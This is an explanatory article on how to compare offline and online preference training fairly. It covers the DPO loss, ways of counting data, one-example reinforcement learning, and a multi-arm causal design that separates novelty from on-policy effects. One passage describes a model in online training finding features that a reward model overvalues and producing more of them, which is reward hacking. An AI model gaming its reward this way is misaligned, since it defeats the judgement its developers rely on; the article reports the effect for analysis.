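# Fair comparison of offline and online preference training when online methods generate new responses

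## How offline and online preference training use data

Preference training is a late stage of language model training in which developers use comparisons between responses to make better responses more probable. It follows pretraining on a very large body of text and, usually, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example responses. The starting model is the model just before preference training begins. Each update changes its parameters a little, and the current model is the version that exists at a given moment.

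Offline preference training uses a fixed set of comparisons collected before training, which developers can reuse as many times as they choose. During online preference training, the current model writes new responses, and a person or another model ranks them. Both methods can use the same prompts and loss function, but they use data so differently that it is hard to compare them fairly.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

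A prompt $x$ is the input text to which a model responds. The model assigns each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (word fragments). Developers sample responses from this distribution, so the same prompt can produce a different response each time.

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label that says which is better. The label comes from a judge, which can be a person, a reward model or a language model prompted to compare the responses. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a large language model as the judge. Such judges can favour a response because it comes first or second, so they had the model score each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Human judges are noisy too. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from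 Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) agreed with one another about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts, compared with 25% for guessing.

The usual statistical treatment therefore makes choice a matter of probability. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

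where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores counts. Equal scores give even odds, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

A reward model estimates these scores. Developers often build it from the starting model by adding a layer that outputs a single number, then train it on preference pairs until preferred responses tend to score higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to raise the scores. Training also penalizes the language model in proportion to the KL divergence, a measure of how far its distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's. The penalty keeps responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves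 some variety.

### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the penalised objective just described, which has a known best solution: take the starting model's probabilities, multiply each by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that they sum to 1. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

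$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big].$$

The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from a preference pair and two language models:

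$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y^+) - \ell(y^-)]\big)\Big], \qquad \ell(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

In this formula, $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs. The current model is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the starting model. The fraction is a response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference, so its logarithm, the log ratio $\ell(y)$, is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if less. The loss falls as the preferred response's log ratio rises relative to the rejected one's. With a large $\beta$, a small change from the reference is enough to lower the loss, so the trained model tends to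 stay closer to the reference.

At the first update, the current model and the reference are identical, so both log ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the preferred response later becomes twice as probable and the rejected response half as probable, the loss falls to 0.63. This assumes $\beta = 0.1$, the value Guo and colleagues chose for DPO, which makes the expression inside $\sigma$ about 0.14.

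How much each pair changes the parameters also varies during training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the gradient raises the probability of $y^+$ and lowers that of $y^-$, with a weight that depends on how wrongly the model orders the two. The weight starts at one half, approaches 1 for a badly misordered pair and shrinks towards 0 once the model separates the pair by a wide margin, so a pair the model has already learned has less effect when it is reused. The loss also constrains only the gap between the responses. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that DPO can lower the probability of both responses, the rejected one more, and that where the lost probability goes is not well understood.

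Nothing in the formula depends on who wrote $y^+$ and $y^-$, or when. The same loss can therefore serve offline and online training.

### One offline update and one online update

Offline DPO needs a preference dataset before training begins. In the original recipe, the starting model generates two responses to each prompt, and people label which one they prefer. Developers often prefer to reuse a public dataset whose responses came from another model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the unknown source of the data.

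In each offline update, the training program draws a stored pair, or in practice a batch of pairs. It computes the probability of both responses in a pair under the current model and the reference model, and uses these four values to calculate the loss. It then adjusts the current model's parameters slightly to lower the loss. An epoch ends when every prompt has been used, and the next epoch reuses the same prompts, responses and labels. Each use of a pair in an update is a pair presentation, so a pair used in three epochs counts as one distinct pair and three presentations. From one epoch to the next, only the current model changes. The reference model's probabilities stay fixed, and Lambert recommends computing them once in advance and looking them up, which saves memory.

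The online procedure of Guo and colleagues starts with less. The program has a list of prompts and no responses, and each update takes four steps:

1. Draw a prompt.
2. Sample two responses to it from the current model.
3. Have the judge rank them, which yields a $y^+$ and a $y^-$.
4. Compute the same loss as in offline training and update the parameters.

In the last step, the program treats the responses and the label as fixed data. It does not calculate how a change in the parameters would have changed what the model wrote or what the judge chose. The prompts in these experiments came from the preference datasets used in the offline runs, so the online and offline runs differed in their responses and labels. Other versions sample more than two responses per prompt. The experiments in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), for instance, generate several candidates and vary the rule for selecting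 which pair to train on.

In the second epoch of an online run, the model writes new responses to each prompt. Sampling is random, so even an unchanged model would probably write different ones, and the model has also changed since the first epoch. The old label applies only to the old pair of responses, so the judge has to rank the new ones. A response that won its comparison in the first epoch might lose to one the model writes in the fifth.

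How often an online model answers the same prompt again depends on the number of epochs, which can be large. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 prompts to train models to follow instructions. An epoch took 32 updates and a run had 1,500, so each prompt came up about 47 times, and the fully online model generated new answers to it each time.

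### Iterative and semi-online training

Writing responses takes time, and few large systems refresh the generating model after every update. Lanchantin and colleagues define an interval $s$ as the number of updates between one refresh of the generating model and the next. Online training has $s = 1$, while offline training has $s = \infty$ because the generating model never changes. Anything in between is semi-online training, for which they tried intervals of 5, 10 and 100. A longer interval is practical because all the prompts within it can go to the generating model at once, on separate machines, without waiting for the next update.

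Iterative DPO is an older method that generates new responses at long intervals. The model trains on a whole set of pairs, then writes new responses, a judge ranks them, and the cycle repeats. Implementations differ in whether they reuse prompts across iterations, which matters for counting data. In the version that Lanchantin and colleagues describe, each iteration covers the entire dataset, so every prompt returns with new responses. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a common alternative in which each iteration uses a separate portion of the prompts, so later iterations add new responses only for new prompts.

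The literature uses the label "online" loosely. *Humanline* (2025) uses "online DPO" for training in rounds, having found that sampling at every step was slower, cost more and gave worse results. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes in a footnote that such methods are strictly "only partially online". To find out how much new data a run used, a reader has to check the sampling interval and how the run treated prompts.

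The interval $s$ sets how out of date the generating model may be, but it also doesn't determine whether a run gets new pairs. Even with $s = \infty$, a frozen starting model could write new responses to the same prompt in every epoch and a judge could rank them, which would give the run an endless supply of new pairs.

### Online and on-policy

That case is easier to describe with a distinction from reinforcement learning, where the model being trained is called the "policy". Training is online if feedback arrives during training, and offline if all of it arrives beforehand. Training is on-policy if the current model wrote the responses, and off-policy if any other model did, including an earlier version of the same one. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps these two distinctions separate. Guo and colleagues separate them less strictly,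 since their definition of online learning also requires responses from the current model, though they allow that online training could in principle be off-policy.

By these definitions, offline DPO is off-policy almost from the start. Even if the starting model wrote every stored response, the first update changes the model slightly, and the gap grows as training continues. If another model wrote the responses, the gap exists before training begins. Guo and colleagues measured how large such a gap can be by computing the probability that GPT-2 Large assigns to responses written by PaLM 2-S. These probabilities were clearly lower than those GPT-2 Large assigned to its own responses.

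*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) had the model generate a batch of responses before training and then trained it on them. This is offline training, but the data is close to on-policy in the early updates. In *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025), some machines generate responses while others update the model. Training is online but partly off-policy, because the responses come from an older copy of the model and the updates may also include old responses from disk. With losses designed for on-policy data, refreshing the copy every one to four updates was enough to keep training stable.

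Many comparisons use stored response pairs from another model for offline training and new pairs from the current model for online training. A difference in results could then come from which model wrote the responses or from whether new ones were generated throughout training.

### Two uses of "offline"

Offline DPO uses no responses generated after training begins. But "offline RLHF" often means that the preference labels are fixed while the model continues to generate new responses. This usage goes back at least to Ziegler and colleagues, who distinguished offline from online data collection. In their offline case, people labelled only texts from the original model, and a reward model learned from those labels. The language model then trained on about two million texts of its own, which the reward model scored. In their online case, people kept labelling new texts during training, and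 the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) follows the same convention. Its offline RLHF collects all its labels on responses from the starting model and fits a reward model to them. For each policy update, the current model then writes a new pair of responses to every prompt in the batch, and the finished reward model scores them. The paper's "online RLHF" is online because it keeps collecting new labels.

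In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) also have the current model write new responses in their online method. Their judge is also a model trained once, on the same preference pairs that the offline method uses directly. This "online" method uses labels in a very similar way to what Asghari and colleagues call offline. Readers could therefore think the two papers disagree about online training, when the papers are comparing different things. The confusion also appears in research papers. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes offline RLHF as training a reward model on a fixed dataset, but its examples are the DPO paper and others that train no reward model.

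By the definitions applied to DPO, "offline RLHF" is online training in which a frozen reward model scores the responses. It uses a fixed set of original preferences and can generate an unlimited number of new responses.

### The problem of a fair comparison

An offline run and an online run can share a starting model, a list of prompts, a loss and a number of updates, yet still use different data. The offline run reuses the same stored pairs in every epoch, while the online run trains on new responses each time and needs a new judgement for each pair. If the online model turns out better, the cause may be that it learned from its own current responses, or that it trained on more varied text and more feedback. Giving the offline run more stored pairs would narrow the difference in data, but it would also change the resources the runs use and perhaps how many prompts they cover. Limiting the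 online run to its first set of responses would make it an offline run. Any comparison has to choose which quantity to hold equal, and that choice affects what a difference in the results can mean.

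## What "the same amount of data" can mean

"Both models were trained on 10,000 examples" can mean 10,000 prompts, 10,000 preference pairs or 10,000 uses of a pair in an update. These counts are equal only when every prompt has one pair and training uses each pair once. Otherwise, matching the models on one count usually leaves them unequal on another.

### Quantities to count

The number of distinct prompts counts each input text once, however often training uses it. Distinct responses and distinct pairs are counted the same way, but the number of pairs can grow faster than the number of responses. A developer can form $k(k-1)/2$ pairs from $k$ responses to one prompt, so three responses make three pairs and four make six. A dataset with many distinct pairs may therefore contain relatively few distinct texts.

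Human and machine labels need separate counts because they differ in cost and in the mistakes they contain. In the main experiments of Guo and colleagues, people labelled the offline pairs and a language model labelled the online ones, so adding up labels across the two runs would mix the two kinds. One label can also take several judgements. Guo and colleagues scored each pair in both orders, which took two calls to the judge per label. A reward model scores responses one at a time, so it needs $k$ scores for $k$ responses, however many pairs the developer forms from them.

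The number of pair presentations is the number of updates multiplied by the number of pairs in each batch. Guo and colleagues used batches of 128 and noticed a change in the model's behaviour after about 2,000 updates, which they counted as roughly 256,000 "samples". In an online run, each of these 256,000 presentations uses a new pair, so the run also requires 512,000 responses, 256,000 machine labels and 512,000 calls to the judge.

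The last quantity is the number of generated tokens, which is the number of responses multiplied by their average length. Length can change a lot during training. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to favour short answers, the average response fell from about 120 tokens to about 90, and when they told it to favour very short answers, the average fell to about 40. Two runs that generate the same number of responses could therefore differ threefold in tokens.

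### The counts for N prompts and E epochs

Suppose both methods go through the same $N$ prompts for $E$ epochs and train on one pair at each visit to a prompt. Both methods then make $NE$ pair presentations.

The offline run has one stored pair per prompt, so it has $N$ distinct pairs and $N$ labels, all collected before training. Each time the online run visits a prompt, the current model writes $k$ responses and the judge labels one pair. The run therefore generates $kNE$ responses, collects $NE$ new labels and trains on $NE$ distinct pairs. If the average response has $L$ tokens, the model generates $kNEL$ tokens.

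The table works through these formulas for 10,000 prompts and three epochs, with four responses per visit and 100 tokens per response.

| Quantity | Offline | Online | Offline example | Online example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct prompts | $N$ | $N$ | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Pair presentations | $NE$ | $NE$ | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Distinct pairs | $N$ | $NE$ | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Distinct responses used in updates | $2N$ | $2NE$ | 20,000 | 60,000 |
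| Labels collected before training | $N$ | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Labels collected during training | 0 | $NE$ | 0 | 30,000 |
| Responses generated during training | 0 | $kNE$ | 0 | 120,000 |
| Tokens generated during training | 0 | $kNEL$ | 0 | 12 million |

The zeros in the table exclude any work done before training. The 20,000 offline responses were written beforehand, and an online judge may have been trained on earlier human labels. The counts of distinct responses and pairs are upper limits, since a model can write the same short answer twice.

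Real systems depart from the formulas in several ways. In the mathematics experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, each pair needed one correct and one incorrect answer, so training skipped any prompt whose answers were all right or all wrong. When they trained on mathematics and general instructions together, this happened for roughly half the mathematics prompts in a batch. The model still generated answers for the skipped prompts, so the run had far fewer pair presentations than prompt visits. A run can also have more pair presentations than prompt visits. In *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models*, Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) trained an image generator that produced 24 candidates from each prompt, which they formed into 12 ranked pairs.

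The number of responses per visit can also vary. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) generates answers in stages and stops as soon as one is correct, so difficult prompts receive more attempts. Some methods generate answers to extra prompts just to find out which are worth training on. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning of Reasoning* (2025) compares such a method with one that predicts prompt difficulty. The two performed about equally well for a given number of training steps, but the predictive method generated far fewer responses.

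The choice of unit can reverse the result of a comparison. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared generating five and 64 answers per mathematics problem. Generating 64 led to faster learning for the same number of training examples, but generating five did better for the same amount of computation.

### Why the counts cannot all match

If the offline dataset stores one pair per prompt and both runs use $N$ prompts for $E$ epochs, each run has $NE$ presentations. The offline run trains on $N$ distinct pairs and the online run trains on $NE$, so the two counts are equal only when $E = 1$. The online run has $E$ times as many distinct pairs regardless of batch size or learning rate.

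A developer could give the offline run 30,000 different prompts, each with one pair, and go through them once. Both runs would then have 30,000 distinct pairs and 30,000 presentations, but the offline run would use three times as many prompts. To match the prompts as well, the developer has to change the number of epochs, the stored data or the online method itself.

### Stopping after one epoch

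With $E = 1$, both runs have $N$ prompts, $N$ distinct pairs and $N$ presentations, so the online run no longer learns from more pairs than the offline run. It still has to generate its responses and obtain their labels during training. If the same judge labelled both sets, a remaining difference in results would suggest that the source and timing of the responses matter.

The drawback is that the run is short. At a batch size of 128, one epoch of 10,000 prompts lasts about 78 updates. Guo and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually to its full value over the first 150 updates, so under their settings the run would end about halfway through this warm-up. Reaching the 2,000 updates at which they saw a visible change would take 256,000 prompts. Smaller batches would give more updates from the same pairs, but each update would be noisier.

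Stopping early also removes repetition from the experiment. With a single epoch, the experiment can't measure how much an offline learner gains from seeing a pair a second time, or when further repeats start to do harm. Developers who plan to train for several epochs on a small set of human preferences would learn little about their own situation.

### Storing a different pair for every epoch

The offline learner can instead receive $E$ different pairs per prompt, all drawn from the starting model before training. In the example, the starting model would write responses for 30,000 pairs, the judge would label them all in advance, and each epoch would use a different pair for each prompt. Both runs would have 10,000 prompts, 30,000 distinct pairs, 30,000 presentations and 30,000 labels. If the starting model also wrote four candidates for every pair, the number of generated responses would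 match too.

The main remaining difference is that the online responses come from the model as it changes during training, while the offline responses all come from the initial model. This makes the second repair the best suited of the three to testing whether keeping the generating model up to date helps.

If the developer forms the three offline pairs from only three responses, the offline run has as many pairs as the online run but half as many texts. For the data to match, both runs also need the same judge and the same rule for choosing a pair from the candidates. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, for example, the judge labels only selected pairs, so the numbers of candidates and labels can vary separately.

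This repair removes much of the appeal of offline training. The developer needs three times as many labels, has to fix the number of epochs before collecting them, and can't simply use an existing dataset. Jiang and colleagues note that many preference datasets contain only one pair per prompt. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, one reason to generate pairs in advance is to avoid frequent calls to a judge during training. All the judging can still be done before training, but offline training no longer reduces the number of judgements. If people do the judging, the extra 20,000 labels could cost more than the rest of the experiment.

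### Reusing the first epoch's online pairs

The third repair reduces the online run's data. The training program stores the pairs from a normal first epoch and presents them again in later epochs. Both runs then have $N$ distinct pairs and $NE$ presentations (10,000 and 30,000 in the example). The online run needs only $N$ new labels and $kN$ generated responses.

After the first epoch, however, this training is no longer online. In a three-epoch run, two thirds of the training reuses old responses and labels, and the model gets no feedback on what it has since learned to write. The comparison is then between two fixed datasets, one of which the model wrote as it was being updated during the first epoch. It can show whether those pairs are better training data than the stored ones, but it provides little evidence about a method that would normally keep generating new responses.

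Milder forms of reuse keep most of the online method. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* describes a method that stores correct responses from earlier steps. If all the new attempts at a problem fail, it replaces one of them with a stored response. The model still generates new responses each time it returns to a problem, so the number of distinct responses keeps growing.

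### Reinforcement learning with "one training example"

The number of prompts is a poor measure of the amount of data, because two runs with the same number of prompts can have very different amounts to learn from. A 2025 study with a single prompt shows how large the difference can be.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs no preference pairs. The model writes a group of answers to a problem, and a program checks each final answer against a known solution. Each update then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

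Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small language model specialised in mathematics, on one geometry problem raised its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training it on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one raised the score to 35.9%. Training on a single algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail worked nearly as well, even though the problem's reference answer, 12.8, was slightly wrong.

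To fill a batch, Wang and colleagues copied the problem 128 times. The model wrote eight answers to each copy, so every step produced 1,024 answers for the program to check. The totals below are 1,024 times the number of steps each run took to reach its best average score.

| | Geometry problem | Algebra problem | Set of 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct prompts | 1 | 1 | 1,209 |
| Steps to best average score | 2,000 | 1,540 | 1,560 |
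| Generated and checked answers | 2,048,000 | 1,576,960 | 1,597,440 |
| Answers per prompt | 2,048,000 | 1,576,960 | about 1,321 |
| Best average score | 35.7% | 35.0% | 35.9% |

In the earlier formula, the geometry run has $N = 1$, $E = 256{,}000$ and $k = 8$. It used about 28% more generated responses than the run on the full set. The study greatly reduced the number of problems a person has to supply, but not the number of responses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method saves no computation and may need more.

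By step 100, the model had written about 100,000 answers to its one training problem and was solving it almost every time. Writing about 1.5 million more answers to the same problem between steps 500 and 2,000 still raised its average benchmark score by another 9.9 percentage points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model kept learning because a separate term in the loss encouraged varied answers, which led to occasional mistakes. Without those mistakes, all eight answers in a group would be correct, and training would have no basis for preferring one over another. The count of checked answers is therefore misleading too, since most of the later checks probably taught the model very little.

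The phrase "one example" also leaves out the search for that problem. They first trained on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps and ranked the problems by how much the model's accuracy on each one varied. At 1,024 answers per step, this preliminary run needed another 512,000 answers. The search seems to have mattered less than one might expect from its size, because many problems with middling or low rankings also raised the score on MATH500, one of the six benchmarks, by around 30 points.

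Much of the improvement came from abilities the starting model already had. In one test, Wang and colleagues rewarded any answer in a format the checking program could read, even if it was wrong. With the algebra problem, this alone raised the average score to 29.2%, which was about two thirds of the gain from rewarding correct answers. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training on one example worked only where the model was already well suited to the task. Even in a favourable case, Qwen2.5-7B reached 65.2% on MATH500 with one example, compared with 71.0% with the full set.

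More responses cannot always replace more prompts. When Wang and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model that had already learned from long written solutions, training on one problem raised the average from 37.4% to 44.3%. Training on 16 problems raised it to 47.9%, and the full set raised it to 49.1%. The single-problem run began to deteriorate after about 100 steps, while the runs with four and 16 problems kept improving for longer. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single problem, written to combine several subjects, gave better results than training on larger datasets. The "one sample" in its title is again one prompt, so it doesn't measure how much text the model generated or how many answers a program checked.

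In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much variety a given number of prompts provides. In their method, a student model writes responses and a teacher model supplies next-token probabilities at every position. With 64 responses per update, one prompt yields tens of thousands of positions for the student to learn from. They sorted the positions reached in training on about 17,000 prompts into 200 clusters of similar contexts, then checked how many clusters smaller sets of prompts would reach. One prompt reached 71.5% of them. In a separate set of runs, training on one prompt produced 72% of the full dataset's improvement after 1,000 updates. Sixteen prompts with clearly different meanings reached 98.9% of the clusters and matched the results of the full dataset.

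## Whether the extra responses are an unfair advantage

After several epochs, an online run has trained on several times as many distinct pairs as an offline run. If the online run does better, a sceptic can object that the extra pairs gave it an unfair advantage, and a defender can answer that producing new pairs is the purpose of online training. They disagree only about what the experiment should measure.

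### The complaint

The sceptic argues that a fair test varies one thing at a time. Online training varies both the source of the responses and the number of pairs. A win for the online model therefore doesn't show that the current model's responses are better training data, pair for pair, than the starting model's.

This reasoning holds for any run of more than one epoch, but it does not establish whether the extra pairs had any effect. Anyone who calls them an unfair advantage also assumes that they helped and that the offline run should have had them too.

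In *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024) write, "Comparing DPO and IPO based solely on offline datasets is not fair." They wanted to compare their own learner with DPO and IPO, a closely related loss, in a bandit simulation, a simplified problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options and receives a noisy reward for each choice. Their learner starts with stored preferences and then collects numerical rewards online, while DPO and IPO use only stored pairs.

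Their remedy was to give DPO an online phase. DPO first learns from the stored preferences, and the program works out which rewards its choices imply. The learner then picks a random option 16% of the time and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimated reward, updating its estimates as real rewards come in. This gives both methods access to new data, but the modified version is no longer DPO, because DPO has no step for learning from numerical rewards.

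Agnihotri and colleagues call it "trivial" that additional online data improves performance. That is reasonable in their simulation, where every new reward carries information about the true value of an option. The judge scoring a language model's responses can be systematically wrong, and then more of its labels may not help. *CroCo* (2026) compared offline and online DPO on a 9-billion-parameter European language model, using the same reward model to score responses for both. On Danish tasks, the offline run's average score rose to about 0.6 above the baseline by step 200 and stayed there. The online run stayed within 0.2 of the baseline throughout, even though it kept generating new responses.

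*CroCo* attributes the result to a feedback loop in online training. The current model finds features that the reward model overvalues, and the high scores for responses with those features lead it to write more of them. The experiment covers one model and doesn't isolate this mechanism, so the explanation is still a hypothesis. The result does show that more new pairs can come with a worse outcome.

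### The reply

A defender of online training can agree with the sceptic about causes and still deny that the extra responses are unfair. Generating new responses at every visit to a prompt is part of the online method, so an experimenter who stops it after one epoch is testing a different method. Similarly, someone comparing learning chess by playing with learning it from a book of old games wouldn't make the player repeat the same ten games to match the book.

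*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives some support to this view. Discussing work by Tang and colleagues, it notes that an offline algorithm whose data stream keeps updating effectively functions as an online one. On that reading, adding new pairs to an offline run, or removing them from an online run, changes which method is being tested.

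The reply successfully defends the method as a whole, but it doesn't support the common explanation that the method works because models learn more from their own current responses. The sceptic's objection still holds against that explanation, because the method could have won due to the number of pairs.

### A free judge and a paid judge

Whether the comparison is unfair to the offline developer also depends on what new pairs cost. In the earlier example of 10,000 prompts and three epochs, the offline run has 10,000 distinct pairs and the online run has 30,000.

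Suppose first that generating and labelling responses are both free and instant. Neither the online nor the offline developer then has a reason to reuse pairs. The offline developer can have the starting model write 30,000 pairs before training and get them all labelled. Nobody in this situation would choose an offline run that repeats 10,000 pairs, so outperforming that run would be little evidence for online training. To show an advantage, online training has to beat the offline run with 30,000 pairs.

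Now suppose people supply every label, at $1 each. The offline labels cost $10,000 and the online labels $30,000. With another $20,000, the offline developer could buy labels for more pairs or new prompts, or hire more careful judges. If the online run wins, the larger budget is therefore part of the reason. If the 10,000 offline labels already exist, as with a public dataset, the offline developer pays nothing more, while the online developer still pays $30,000. The online run also needs people available to label responses while the model trains.

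Agnihotri and colleagues simulated a learner that loses some reward for each comparison it requests. It requests one only when its estimates for the two best options are close, because a label is unlikely to change its choice when one option is clearly ahead. Few studies comparing offline and online DPO do anything similar. Instead, the online run requests a label every time it visits a prompt, whether or not the label is useful enough to justify the request.

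The advantage is unfair to the extent that the offline developer could have obtained the same pairs for the same money and the experimenter withheld them. Many real cases fall between wholly fair and wholly unfair, because a reward model trained on a fixed set of human preferences can label new pairs cheaply.

### Total effects and controlled direct effects

Terms from causal inference separate the two sides' questions. A confounder influences both the choice of method and the result. For example, if laboratories with larger models tended to choose online training, model size would confound a survey of published models by making online training look better than it is. An experimenter avoids this problem by starting both runs from the same model.

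Choosing online training leads to new pairs in every epoch, and these extra pairs may improve the model. This makes them a mediator, which is a variable that carries part of a cause's effect. They don't bias a comparison of the two methods as a confounder would, because they didn't exist before the experimenter chose the method and had no influence on that choice.

The total effect of choosing online training is the difference in results when each method produces as many distinct pairs as it normally would, so it includes whatever the extra pairs contribute. The controlled direct effect is the difference that remains when the experimenter gives both runs the same number of distinct pairs. It measures the effect of having the current model write the responses.

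A developer choosing between two training programs, with a list of prompts and an inexpensive judge, needs the total effect, while a researcher asking whether a model learns more from its own current responses needs the controlled direct effect. If the total effect is large and the controlled direct effect is close to zero, the developer could get nearly all the benefit from a large enough offline dataset of responses that the starting model generates in advance.

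The choice between offline and online training also affects costs, which neither effect includes. Whether a total effect of 12 points is worth having might depend on the price per label.

### Three runs with one judge

An experimenter can estimate both effects with three training runs, or arms:

- **Arm A:** the starting model writes one pair per prompt before training, and every epoch repeats those pairs.
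- **Arm B:** the starting model writes a new pair per prompt for every epoch.
- **Arm C:** the current model writes a new pair per prompt in every epoch.

Arm A is ordinary offline training, arm B is offline training with a different stored pair for each epoch, and arm C is ordinary online training.

All three arms need the same judge, the same number of candidate responses per pair and the same rule for choosing between them. If arm C trains on the best and worst of 25 responses and arm A on two random ones, the responses in arm C's pairs will differ much more clearly in quality, whichever model wrote them. A separate judge should score the finished models, because a model can learn to exploit the judge used to train it.

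Arms A and B can share their first epoch, using exactly the same pairs, and separate only when arm A begins to repeat.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the finished models' win rates against the starting model are 60% for arm A, 64% for arm B and 72% for arm C. The total effect of online training is 12 percentage points (C minus A). Of these, 4 points (B minus A) come from novelty, meaning new pairs in place of repeated ones. The other 8 points (C minus B) come from having the current model write the responses, since arms B and C both receive new pairs.

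With these results, the sceptic would be right that some of the online lead came from extra pairs, but most of it remained when both runs had the same number of pairs, as the defender argued. If arm B had instead reached 71%, almost the whole lead would have come from novelty, and a developer could have obtained it without generating any text during training.

### The fourth run

The split of 4 and 8 points depends on the order of the changes, which here start from arm A, add new pairs and then change which model writes them. An experimenter could just as well change the model first. That requires arm D, in which the current model writes the pairs and later training repeats them. Suppose arm D's win rate is 63%.

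| | Repeated pairs | New pairs every epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model writes | A: 60% | B: 64% |
| Current model writes | D: 63% | C: 72% |

The 12-point lead divides differently when calculated through arm D. Switching from the starting model to the current model while pairs repeat adds 3 points (D minus A), and then allowing new pairs adds 9 (C minus D). New pairs account for three quarters of the lead by this route, compared with a third by the first.

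The two routes disagree because the factors interact. New pairs are worth 4 points when the starting model writes them and 9 when the current model does. The size of the interaction is the difference between those values:

$$(C - D) - (B - A) = C - B - D + A = 72 - 64 - 63 + 60 = 5.$$

These 5 points appear only when both changes are present, so no calculation can show that they belong to either one. The experimenter could average the two routes, which would give novelty 6.5 points and the current model 5.5, but the average is a convention for dividing the 5 points and adds no information about how the model learned. The current model's controlled direct effect is 8 points with new pairs and 3 with repeated ones, so a report of either figure should say which kind of pairs the experimenter used.

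An interaction in this direction is plausible because new pairs from the current model can reveal mistakes it has only recently begun to make, while new pairs from an unchanged starting model are more of the same kind of text. The opposite interaction is also possible. If the main danger were the model memorising a small dataset, either change might protect against it, and making both would help little more than making one. With 70% for arm B, 69% for arm D and the same values for A and C as before, novelty would add 10 points by the first route and 3 by the second.

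The interaction may also depend on how far the starting model is from the best behaviour. Arm B adds only more of what the starting model tends to write, so it may rarely include the kinds of responses the model has yet to learn. In the bandit simulation, which also appears in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025), the best results required online learning when the best policy was far from the reference policy.

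Arm D is harder to build than the others. The obvious version is an online run that reuses its first-epoch pairs, but these soon become out of date. Another version trains on each new batch three times in a row, so the responses stay close to what the current model would write. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, works in a similar way. As Lanchantin and colleagues explain, it can make several updates on one batch of responses and corrects for the small change in the model between updates. Both versions of arm D use the same number of distinct pairs, but their win rates could differ because the repeats come an epoch apart in the first and immediately in the second.

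Measuring the interaction also takes a lot of evaluation. AlpacaEval 2, a common test of how well models follow instructions, has 805 questions. With a win rate near 65%, the standard error from 805 independent comparisons is about 1.7 percentage points. It rises to about 2.4 points for the difference between two arms and 3.4 for the interaction, which combines all four. A true interaction of 5 points could easily go undetected, and random variation between training runs would add to the error. Using the same questions for every arm should help somewhat, because some of the variation then cancels.

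### How close published experiments come

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that implementation differences make a fair comparison difficult, and that online methods usually need more computation. They gave both methods the same loss, prompts and basic settings, so that only the source of the responses differed. They then compared the models at equal KL divergence from the starting model, which they treated as a measure of how much optimisation each method had done. In a separate test, they trained an offline learner on all the pairs from the online run in shuffled order, so that it saw the same data but not in the order it was generated.

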